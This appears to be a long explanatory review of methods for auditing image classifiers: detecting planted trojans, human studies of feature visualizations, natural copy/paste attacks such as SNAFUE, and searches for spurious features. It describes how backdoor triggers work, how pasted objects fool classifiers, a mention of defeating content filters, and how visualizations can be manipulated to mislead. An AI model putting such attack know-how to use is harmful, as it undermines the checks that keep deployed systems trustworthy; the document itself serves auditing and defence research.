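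Weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller networks, when the auditor has known clean and trojaned networks for comparison. On large networks, the traces of a trojan become too faint. Trigger inversion takes more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks grew. In the five image-classification rounds for which they list its results, the best team's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.93, but another team's inversion method scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds.

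These classifiers were trained on images less like ordinary photographs than ImageNet's. Hussein and colleagues point out that the TrojAI image collections were synthetic, and that no public set of trojaned image classifiers before their own had more than 200 classes. The triggers included coloured polygons and Instagram-style filters, so the rounds tested some style trojans. According to Reese and colleagues, inversion still assumes that the trigger is consistent and has a small effect on the network's features. Inversion can fail when several triggers share a target class or when a trigger resembles harmless patterns.

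One TrojAI entry, TopoTrigger, reconstructs several candidate triggers for a network, favouring compact shapes that differ from one another. It measures each candidate's shape, colour and effect on the labels. A small network then does roughly what a survey participant does, using these measurements to classify whether the trigger looks planted. TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of networks it was trained on. A person needs no such training set to find a smiley face suspicious in a picture that is supposed to show a bullfrog, but can't look through a thousand networks.

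Reese and colleagues say a weakness of weight analysis is that it doesn't reveal what the trojan is, so it may not prove that anyone tampered with the network. They suggest using weight analysis for a quick first screening, then confirming the suspicious cases by trigger inversion.

### What an auditor can do with a "yes"

A program that only reports whether a network has a trojan may be enough if the auditor can use another network instead, but false alarms are a problem. In the six tests behind its 93% average, FeatureRE found 92 of the 100 trojaned networks and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean ones. If an auditor ran it on 10,000 downloaded networks, 100 of them with trojans, those rates would flag 92 trojaned networks and about 495 clean ones. Only about one in six flagged networks would have a trojan.

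A program can check an alarm as well as a person can, by pasting the reconstructed trigger into new photographs and counting the wrong labels. It can also attempt a repair without anyone seeing the trigger. FeatureRE reverses the sign of the activations that its mask selects, which lowered the trojans' average success rate from 96.8% to 0.3% on small networks and left accuracy on clean images nearly unchanged. Reese and colleagues are more cautious about repairs in general and write that defenders can't be certain afterwards that a network is clean.

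A person who looks at the trigger can judge when the mistake is likely to happen, which none of these programs do. An engineer who learns that a network labels forks "cicada" can see that photographs of dinner tables may be misclassified, look for mislabelled forks in the training data and check whether spoons have the same effect. If the trigger is random-looking pixels, an auditor knows that the mistake will hardly ever happen unless someone causes it on purpose.

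A yes-or-no answer is much less useful for flaws that arise in ordinary training. Reese and colleagues found that networks often learn exploitable shortcuts on their own. If nearly every large classifier has such a flaw, the correct answer is nearly always "yes", and the auditor needs to know which cue the network relies on.

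## Laboratory tests of whether people can read feature visualizations

In the trojan surveys, people could miss the fork because a tool never reproduced it or because they didn't recognize it in the tool's images. Since 2020, several groups have run controlled experiments on how well people interpret such images, using ordinary networks with no planted flaws. Participants see images that strongly activate one unit of a network, then predict how the unit will respond to photographs. In most of these experiments, the unit is a channel in an inner layer. A channel responds to the same feature at every position in the image, and its activation is the average over all positions.

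### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used InceptionV1, an older ImageNet classifier also called GoogLeNet, and made synthetic images with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues. For each channel, a participant saw nine synthetic images that activate it strongly on one side of the screen, nine that activate it as little as possible on the other, and two photographs in between. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to say which one activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In other rounds, the eighteen reference images were photographs with extreme activations, or there were no reference images.

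Ten people who already knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and close to 50% without any. With photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, participants were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

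The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 channels. People again scored 91% with photographs, but only 72% with synthetic images in the same layout, down from 82%. The reason is unclear, since both the people and the channels had changed, but the drop suggests that 82% is an unreliable estimate. Borowski and colleagues say they designed everything to get the best performance possible, for instance by choosing photographs from the two extremes.

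The second experiment also bears on Filan's question of whether experts would have done better in the trojan survey. The ten participants with neural network experience and the thirteen without did not differ significantly in accuracy. But the researchers explained the task to everyone in person, and after each answer the screen showed whether it was right. The trojan survey offered neither, so expertise might still have mattered there.

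One possible reason for the weaker results is that synthetic images drive a channel far beyond its normal range, activating it about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization once the activation matched that of a photograph, but the resulting images were low in contrast and hardly resembled anything.

### Answering by elimination

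Some participants said that the weakly activating images helped them a lot, because they could rule out the photograph that resembled those images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this strategy helps. They repeated the test with photographs as references, but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Without help from the weakly activating images, people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer.

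So the 83% that an earlier study reported for that ResNet-50 overstates how well people understood its units. The vision transformer scored 80% but ranks ahead of the ResNet-50 when each is measured against its own baseline.

Elimination can't explain why people did better with photographs than with synthetic images, however. In one condition of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. People were right 73% of the time with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

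### Hiding part of a photograph

Advocates of feature visualization replied to these results that a synthetic image should contain only what drives a channel's activation. By contrast, the photographs that activate a channel most strongly may all show dogs even if the channel responds only to their eyes. An auditor would want synthetic images for this reason when checking whether a network responds to a cow or to the grass around it.

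Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested it on 18 channels of the same network. They took a photograph $x$ that strongly activates a channel and covered part of it with a plain square $W$ of 90 by 90 pixels. They tried every position and kept the two extremes:

$$W_{\text{worst}} = \arg\min_W f(x_{\setminus W}) \qquad\qquad W_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_W f(x_{\setminus W})$$

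Here $f$ is the channel's activation and $x_{\setminus W}$ is the photograph with the square on it. Participants saw both versions and chose which one activated the channel more. If a channel responds to grass, for example, someone who understands this will choose the version in which the square hides the cow rather than the grass.

The researchers recruited 50 online participants for each kind of reference image. The table puts their results next to the earlier ones.

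| Experiment | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 2020, first experiment | About 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, 2020, second experiment, 18 reference images | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Two photographs, 2020, second experiment, one reference image | Not tested | 65% | 73% |
| One photograph with two different parts hidden, 2021 | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

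Without reference images, 40 of 100 answers were wrong. Synthetic images corrected about seven of those, as did photographs and a mixture of the two. Simple rules that ignore the channel did almost as well. Always choosing the version that hides less of the main object was correct 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the one where the square covers the plainer area.

The task was hard even for Zimmermann and colleagues, two of whom took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. The test is also imprecise, as they acknowledge, because a square of fixed size may cover the eye and half the face at once. The result therefore doesn't rule out that synthetic images sometimes help people distinguish causes from features that merely accompany them, but it does show that one can't assume they do.

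### Larger and newer networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that larger networks and networks trained on more data were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which is small by current standards. The study ran the two-photograph test on nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants and 767 units. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time on all of them.

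Photographs worked better than synthetic images on every network for which the researchers tested both. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they didn't trust the available method. Synthetic images worked better on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than on an ordinary one, as one would expect if adversarial noise is part of the problem.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the photographs to choose from at around the 99th percentile of the unit's activation, which is still strong, instead of at the very ends of its range. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and nearly to chance with synthetic images. An image of what activates a unit most apparently gives people little help in judging photographs that activate it somewhat less. A spurious cue may well have that kind of moderate effect, raising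 a class's score enough to change a close decision without bringing it near the maximum.

### Better pictures

The Fourier method may simply be a poor one for modern networks. It slows the growth of fine waves but doesn't forbid them, and Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that on a vision transformer its images contain far more fine detail than photographs do. Their own method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over natural photographs. The program can only shift the waves against one another:

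$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

The list $r$ holds the fixed strengths of the waves, $\varphi$ holds their shifts (the phases), which the program adjusts, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves to make an image. The shifts determine where edges and shapes appear, and people mainly rely on these to recognize objects.

Fel and colleagues gave 174 people the occlusion task for output-layer units, each of which represents one class, in three networks. People who saw MACO's images chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw the Fourier images. People who saw the Fourier images did not do significantly better than people who saw no images. The vision transformer's units were the hardest to read.

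This is the laboratory result closest to the trojan surveys, where Fourier images for class outputs also did no better than guessing.

It is less clear that MACO would find trojans. Fel and colleagues also measured quality by giving the images to six other classifiers. For visualizations of a ResNet, these classifiers gave the intended label to 82–97% of MACO's images and 20–64% of the Fourier images. A perfect picture of the smiley face for "bullfrog" would fail this test, because no classifier without the trojan would label a smiley face "bullfrog". Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal spurious features, and would then score worse on their measures.

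The same concern applies to VITAL, a more recent method. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximizing the activation. They look for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. For each channel, the program sorts the activations of the synthetic image and of the references by size and penalizes the differences:

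$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - z'_{(i)}\big)^2$$

Here $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest activation in the synthetic image and $z'_{(i)}$ the $i$-th smallest in the references. Suppose a channel for eyes has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 9 at four positions in a photograph. A synthetic image with one eye in a different position has a loss of zero, while one covered in eyes, with 9 at all four positions, has a loss of about 61. The loss therefore discourages the repeated patterns that make many visualizations hard to read. Görgün and colleagues report that people in their user study found the results easier to understand.

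For a class output, the references are photographs of that class. Clean photographs of bullfrogs contain no smiley face, so the loss steers the search away from it. If the auditor has the poisoned training images, the smiley face may well appear in the visualization, but it would also be obvious in the references. Cues common in ordinary photographs, such as grass behind cows, should still appear, but so should everything else common in those photographs.

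### Pointing and describing

People taking the two-choice tests don't have to say what a unit detects, as an auditor does. Colin and colleagues instead had participants click where they thought a feature appeared in a new photograph, or describe the feature in their own words. The features come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and each of these features is meant to represent just one.

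For the clicking task, a heatmap marks how much each pixel contributes to the feature's activation. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the map's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2\,p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2\,(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 80% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel at the 90th percentile scores 0.75 and a click on one at the 70th scores 0.44. A click on an average pixel always scores 0.5, whether the feature covers a small spot or half the photograph.

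The analysis covers 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two were trained to classify ImageNet in the usual way, and the other four were foundation models, trained on broader data or without labels for use in many tasks. The larger of the two classifiers had a median score of 86 out of 100, while the four foundation models, which were of similar size, scored between 71 and 80. People also agreed less when describing the foundation models' features.

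DINOv2, one of the foundation models, came last in the clicking task and in agreement between descriptions, yet people were more confident about its features than about any other network's. An auditor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have understood a picture.

The best predictor of a network's score was how tightly its features were confined to small regions of the image (rank correlation 0.91). This fits the trojan surveys, where people often recognized patches and objects but almost never a style that covered the whole image. However, the finding is only a correlation across six networks, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual units and found no reliable one.

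These tests can't show whether synthetic images helped, because every participant saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and heatmaps. Participants may have relied mostly on the photographs.

### How far the results apply to finding flaws

The laboratory tests always provide photographs that contain the feature, because both the reference and test images come from ImageNet. An auditor has no photographs containing the clownfish patch, so the 92% doesn't apply there. Suitable photographs exist for forks and most spurious features, and the laboratory results suggest looking at the photographs that raise a class's score most before synthesizing anything.

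Photographs are easier to read than synthetic patches, but SNAFUE's photographs did worse in the survey by Casper and colleagues, possibly because its search returned the wrong ones.

People get some information from synthetic images of single inner neurons, but less than the images seem to offer. This fits the weak results for inner neurons in work on trojans. Someone who controls a network can also deliberately make its visualizations misleading, as *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) showed.

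A visualization does well in the laboratory tests if it helps people predict how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, while an auditor is looking for responses that ordinary photographs seldom or never reveal. If a tool drew only smiley faces for "bullfrog", it would have found the trojan, but its images would not help anyone decide whether a photograph of a frog or one of a teapot activates the "bullfrog" output more. A method that does badly in the laboratory tests could still be useful to an auditor, and tuning a method to do well on them may make it worse at revealing unexpected responses.

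## Natural image combinations that fool ordinary classifiers

An auditor who sees something unexpected in a synthesized image of an ordinary network has no known flaw to check the guess against. With a classifier, the auditor can test the guess by a copy/paste attack. Suppose the image suggests that the network treats cats as evidence for "carton". The auditor pastes a photograph of a cat into photographs of envelopes and counts how many the network now labels "carton". The pasted object is real and has a name, so a change of label is better evidence for the guess than a successful synthetic patch, which may work through a texture that nobody notices. Casper and colleagues mention that such attacks also happen outside the laboratory, where people have got pornographic pictures past content filters by inserting other images into them.

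To measure such an attack, Casper and colleagues subtract the mistakes that the network makes anyway:

$$s = \frac{n_{\text{pasted}} - n_{\text{plain}}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of photographs of the source class, and $n_{\text{plain}}$ and $n_{\text{pasted}}$ are how many of them the network assigns to the target class before and after the pasting. If it labels 2 of 50 envelopes "carton" without the cat and 30 with it pasted in, the success rate is 56%.

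### A baseball and a whale

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found some of the first such combinations on ImageNet in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They passed a million training photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at a single random position in each photograph. They laid out the resulting vectors on a plane, with similar ones close together, and divided the plane into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the vectors and synthesized an image, called an icon, that excites the layer in the average pattern. An icon therefore shows a combination of activations that real photographs produce, whereas ordinary feature visualization usually shows what excites a single neuron.

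They also estimated how strongly each activation vector $h$ supports a class $c$, by multiplying it with the gradient of the class's logit:

$$\text{attribution}_c(h) = h \cdot \nabla_h S_c$$

Carter and colleagues compared two classes by ordering the icons from left to right according to the difference between their attributions to each class. For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the icons at the "scuba diver" end included shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic. The metallic icon supported a third class, "steam locomotive", even more strongly. They added a picture resembling it to a photograph labelled "snorkel" and watched how the scores changed. They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks.

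The same reasoning was applied to "grey whale" and "great white shark", where one icon on the shark side supported various kinds of ball, above all "baseball". The network apparently responds to red stitching on white leather as it does to white teeth and a pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". A third comparison, of "frying pan" with "wok", linked noodles to "wok". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect, and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set simply has more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

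In all three cases, the clue was an icon that strongly supported a class outside the comparison ("steam locomotive", "baseball" or, for the noodles, "carbonara"). A person had to notice the icon, think of an object that looked like it, and find a picture of that object.

### Neurons described in words

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the icon with a sentence. Their program, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked, and writes a description of what these regions share. It learned to do this from about 60,000 descriptions that paid annotators wrote for 20,000 neurons. Of the candidate descriptions $d$ for a set of regions $E$, it picks the one with the highest value of

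$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these regions this way. The second, with $\lambda = 0.2$, favours descriptions that people rarely use for other neurons. In a made-up example, "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "animals and vehicles" has 0.08 and 0.001. The scores (with natural logarithms) are −1.70 and −1.14, so the method chooses the more specific description.

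The researchers then looked for neurons whose descriptions combined very different things. In a ResNet-18, they found one that MILAN had labelled as detecting animals and vehicles. Judging by its connections to the output layer, it strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They pasted animals or vehicles into three validation photographs that contained neither. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the network classified the image as "amphibian", a label Hernandez and colleagues describe as completely unrelated to the pasted object.

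In ImageNet, however, "amphibian" is short for "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", a class whose photographs show vehicles that can both drive and float. The network's answer was therefore close to correct for a military vehicle. The example shows that a pasted object can outweigh the main one, but it is poor evidence that the network confuses animals with vehicles.

MILAN's descriptions can also be wrong. It described a neuron that responds to brass instruments, among other things, as detecting noodle dishes. Hernandez and colleagues call its descriptions partial and potentially noisy. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, says that MILAN's need for its own collection of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks.

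### Bees, flies and traffic lights

Casper's team used their generator-made patches in the same way in 2021. They chose a source and a target class, trained patches to make a classifier label any photograph of the source as the target, and looked for patches that resembled natural objects. The patches that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so the team tried pasting in traffic lights. Adding one to a photograph changed the label from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. The patches meant to change the label from Indian to African elephant were blue, and pasting blue objects beside Indian elephants changed the label in the same way.

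Casper and colleagues checked whether they could have gotten the same ideas from ordinary feature visualization. They synthesized images for both classes of each pair and found limited evidence of anything like a traffic light in the "fly" images. The images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". This is probably because feature visualization searches for what is typical of flies, whereas a patch trained on photographs of bees has to add whatever those photographs lack to be classified as flies. An auditor who worries about a particular mistake should therefore prefer a tool that works on photographs of the source class.

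### Why the examples don't give a success rate

To test their guesses on more than one photograph, Carter and colleagues took ten patches for each comparison, including the one from the example, and pasted them into 1,000 training photographs of the source class. The classifier gave the target label in about 40% of cases, or about 50% when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also compared each patch with a square of random noise, because covering part of a whale with any patch removes evidence for "whale".

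The patches' success rate of two in five covers only comparisons that had already produced a good example. To work out how often a hypothesis drawn from a visualization is right, an auditor would also need to know about the failures. Carter and colleagues say that some comparisons reveal no such patches and that some icons have little or no effect, but they don't give a count of either. They also tested only one network.

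The 2021 study also leaves unclear how often its attacks work. For most pairs, Casper's team chose from ten natural patches, then showed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the chosen patch raised the target's confidence most. A patch that worked on only those six, or 12% of the photographs, could look perfect in this display. The team also tried a fourth pair, traffic lights to flies, which they later described as unsuccessful. Three successes in four attempts don't establish a general success rate, because the pairs weren't drawn at random from the 999,000 possible ones. Casper and colleagues call the evaluation a proof of concept.

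In all three studies, the researchers made the guesses themselves, and they knew the tool and could try again after a failure. None of the studies tested whether outsiders could use the visualizations to predict which object would fool the network.

### SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18

SNAFUE automates the guessing by searching for natural photographs that affect the network the way synthetic patches do. Casper and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-18 with no planted trojans. They started with the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, three from each of the three earlier studies. Given the source and target classes, SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine. In most cases these resembled the objects that people had found, but SNAFUE also found some that the earlier studies had missed.

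Six of the nine attacks came from other networks, an InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50. SNAFUE found similar weaknesses in a ResNet-18, which suggests that they come from something the networks share, such as the training photographs. But people had already established that these nine pairs of classes were vulnerable. The result shows that a program can find the object once the classes have been chosen, but it doesn't show how often the program would succeed on a pair that nobody had tried.

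In a much larger experiment, Casper and colleagues took each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and chose the five other classes to which the network gave the most confidence on photographs of that class. For envelopes, one of the five was cartons. SNAFUE returned ten natural patches for each of the resulting 5,000 pairs. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%.

The ten patches for a pair often show the same thing, so the 3,451 patches represent fewer distinct flaws. Casper and colleagues also report that the best patch worked at least half the time for 963 of the 5,000 pairs. On average, these pairs had between three and four patches that worked this often.

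They add that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, some natural patch fooled the network on at least one photograph. This sounds impressive but is nearly meaningless. Each pair had ten patches and 50 photographs, which makes 500 attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

### What the control means

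For comparison, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them as strictly as SNAFUE's. They report a success rate of 10.4%, presumably the share of these patches that worked at least half the time. If so, patches from photographs of cartons made the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons more often than SNAFUE's patches did.

The control patches contain the object that the network is supposed to detect, so a result below the control doesn't mean that the method does nothing. If someone pastes a carton into a photograph of an envelope, "carton" is a reasonable answer. The control's 10.4% success rate is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a baseline. It shows how hard it is to change the label with a pasted square that covers about 15% of the photograph, even when the square shows the right object. SNAFUE's patches, from which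 the program had removed images that the network associates with the target, worked about two-thirds as often.

Casper and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen photographs. One could take 300 natural images at random for each pair, keep the ten that work best, and calculate what percentage reach 50%. If 6% did, SNAFUE's search would contribute almost nothing, and if 0.5% did, the search would account for most of the successes. Testing a square of noise, as in the study of the baseball, would also have helped measure how much of the effect comes from covering the envelope.

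Both percentages are probably somewhat too high. SNAFUE chose its ten patches by how well they worked on all 50 of ImageNet's validation photographs of the source class. The final score appears to have used the same photographs. If it did, some patches were chosen partly because they happened to work on those images. The control went through the same kind of screening, so this affects the comparison less than the percentages themselves.

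The count of 963 pairs also doesn't distinguish those that reveal a flaw a person could describe. Casper and colleagues write that SNAFUE easily finds hundreds of vulnerabilities that are very easy to interpret, but they wrote the descriptions, such as "white fur", themselves. Only the trojan survey tested SNAFUE's images on other people, who chose from a list of options and were right 39% of the time.

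### Clothing and traffic

The 5,000 pairs were easy targets because the network already confused the classes. For a harder test, Casper and colleagues paired ten kinds of clothing, such as suits and jerseys, with ten things found in traffic, such as fire engines and street signs. They were thinking of a car's vision system failing to notice a pedestrian. They used clothing to stand in for pedestrians because ImageNet has few classes for people, and clothing in photos is usually worn by someone.

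Of the 1,000 natural patches for these 100 pairs, only one worked on at least half the photographs. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half, so the network had weaknesses that an attacker could use. Casper and colleagues leave open whether SNAFUE failed to find natural objects that exploit these weaknesses or few such objects exist.

A target-class control would have helped for these pairs too, but they report none. In their 2021 tests, small pasted photographs of the target class had almost no effect. A picture of a fire engine pasted onto a suit might therefore fail nearly as often as SNAFUE's patches, though those covered more than twice as much of the photograph as the 2021 patches.

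Casper and colleagues also point out that 54% of the patches worked on at least one photograph. A patch with a success rate of only 1.5% has about a 53% chance of working on at least one of 50 photographs. Such rare failures could still matter in a car that processes millions of images, but a person could learn little about what the car will get wrong by looking at ten patches.

### Biased photographs and odd resemblances

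Casper and colleagues sort the flaws SNAFUE finds into two kinds. One kind comes from bias in the training photographs. Pasting cats into photographs of envelopes makes the network label them "carton", and pasting young children into photographs of tandem bicycles makes it label them "tricycle". Cats like to sit in boxes and children ride tricycles, so the network has presumably learned these associations from photographs that show them together. The noodles in the wok are another flaw of this kind.

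Other flaws come from the way the network represents images. It treats black and white birds like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs. Crabs and cars probably don't appear together in photos often enough to have taught the network a connection. Casper and colleagues presume that some of the network's internal features respond to both, as one detector in InceptionV1 apparently did to baseball stitching and a shark's mouth.

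The distinction affects how to repair the network. For cats in cartons, an engineer can add photographs of cats with other objects, or of empty cartons. For red cars and crabs, the objective was right but the network still learned a rule that confuses them, so it is less obvious which photographs to add. Casper and colleagues propose training on the pasted images themselves, but they did not try this on these flaws.

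They assigned each example to a kind by judging what was plausible. Anyone with the training set could check the biased ones by comparing the share of photographs labelled "carton" that contain a cat with the share for "envelope". An auditor without the training set would have only the pasted images to go by.

### Five ways the search fails

Casper and colleagues describe five ways SNAFUE can fail, and more than one can apply to the same pair. The simplest is that the image collection lacks the feature. The auditor would have trouble noticing this, because the program always returns its ten best images, however poor they are.

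SNAFUE can also miss a feature that the collection does contain. When Casper and colleagues added the planted patches to its pool, it still missed two of the four patch trojans. This is the only one of the five failures whose frequency they measured, and four cases are too few to estimate the rate well (the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 93%). The result is still worrying because the pool held the exact pictures that the researchers had trained the network to respond to, which made the search easier than any an auditor would face on an ordinary network.

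The synthetic patches that guide the search may be part of the problem. In a separate test on 100 random pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues found that the natural images the program selected were about equally effective with anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches. Screening more natural images did help. They think the synthetic patches are largely redundant, which means the method needs little compute, but also that ten patches may all reveal the same weakness and miss others.

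Another failure is that some images work for an uninteresting reason. When SNAFUE searched for images that would make a network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, it returned pictures of African elephants, which its filter for images resembling the target class should have removed. Confusing two elephant species reveals little about how the network handles hippopotamuses. The 6.9% comes from similar classes, where this failure seems most likely, and nobody has counted how many of the 3,451 successful patches are of this kind.

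In other cases the images have nothing visible in common to suggest why they work. One example is the ten patches that make the network classify damselflies as dragonflies. They may share a feature that the network detects and people don't see, or each may work for a different reason.

The last failure is ambiguity, where the images have too much in common. In the patches for turning redbones into vizslas (both brown hunting dogs), brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass each appear in several images. Any of these features could cause the new label, and pasting in the whole photograph again would not show which one does. An auditor could instead paste grass without a dog, or a dog without grass, and see which keeps the label "vizsla".

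## Spurious features found with generated images

In *Inceptionism*, Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesized images for one network's "dumbbell" class and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training photographs may not have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and proposed visualization as a way to check whether a network has learned the right features.

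They didn't test the guess, and the pictures alone don't show how much the arm matters. The network may respond a little more strongly when a photograph includes an arm and still recognize a dumbbell on a rack. Or it may label a bare arm "dumbbell", which would cause mistakes that a test on ordinary photographs of dumbbells wouldn't reveal. Later researchers have searched hundreds of ImageNet classes for cues like the arm, and some have tried to find out which ones cause mistakes.

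### Clearer pictures from robust networks

Most of the work with human labellers used adversarially robust networks. During adversarial training, a program slightly alters each training photograph in whatever way most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered photograph with the correct label, so the network learns to ignore tiny changes. Gradient ascent on such a network can't raise an output with invisible noise, so it produces larger patterns, which people can often recognize without an image generator.

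Robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The robust network in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) classified 57.4% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. An auditor who receives an ordinary network would therefore inspect a robust stand-in and hope that both have the same flaws. That is reasonable for flaws that come from the training photographs, but it would not work for a trojan in the auditor's network, because a stand-in trained on clean photographs wouldn't have it.

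### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, paid online workers to judge what the neurons of a robust ResNet-50 detect. For each class, they kept the five penultimate neurons with the highest contribution to the logit, averaged only over the training photographs that the network assigns to the class. Casper and colleagues used nearly the same score to choose ten inner neurons for the trojan survey. Earlier work had looked for neurons whose activation is associated with mistakes. Singla and Feizi rejected that approach because a network can use a spurious cue to classify every photograph of a class correctly, leaving no mistakes to look for.

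For each neuron, the workers saw the five photographs of the class that activate it most, heatmaps of the active regions, and copies of the photographs altered by gradient ascent to raise the activation further. The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responds to the wires. The workers also read a definition of the class and looked at three typical photographs of it. They decided whether the neuron's feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each neuron, and the majority answer became its label.

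The study covered 232 classes, mostly ones on which several networks did especially well or badly. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than at the top of the ranking, so Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough search would have to look at more than five neurons per class.

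They then checked whether ordinary networks depend on these cues, by adding random noise to the part of the photograph that the heatmap marks:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $m$ is the heatmap, $z$ is the noise and $\sigma$ is its strength. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the regions that belong to the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some region of the object. This is a lenient comparison, because it sets the most damaging spurious region against the least damaging part of the object.

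The noise test shows that a network uses the water when the photograph contains a drake, but not that it would label a photograph of empty water "drake".

### Spurious features that work alone

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful spurious features, which they define as features that make the classifier choose a class when the class object isn't in the photograph. Their main example is the bird feeder, which the network had linked with "hummingbird".

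They replaced single neurons with combinations of neurons. For each training photograph $x$ of a class $c$, let $\psi(x)$ be the list of contributions $w_{cj}\,a_j(x)$ (weight times activation), one for each neuron, and let $\bar{\psi}$ be the average list. The logit is the sum of the contributions plus a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which the contributions vary most from photograph to photograph. A group of photographs that share a feeder should differ from the others in a similar way, and this gives the feeder a direction of its own. The logit splits into one part for each direction:

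$$S_c(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x) \qquad\qquad \alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l \rangle \, \langle \psi(x) - \bar{\psi},\, v_l \rangle$$

where $\langle \mathbf{1}, v_l \rangle$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. Suppose a class has only two neurons and the feeder direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A photograph whose contributions exceed the average by 3 and 4 has an inner product of 5 with this direction, and the entries of the direction add up to 1.4, so $\alpha = 7$. The feeder accounts for the photograph's entire extra logit. If the contributions differ from the average by 4 and −3, the inner product is 0 and the feeder accounts for none of it.

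For each direction, a program starts from a plain grey image and changes it, within a small limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. Singla and Feizi started from photographs that already contained the cue, so their images could exaggerate it. In an image that starts grey, a feeder can appear only if the network's weights produce it. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for the 128 directions with the most variation in each class and kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. The program didn't optimize that confidence directly, so if a picture of a feeder and no bird still gets a high score for "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough for the network to predict the class.

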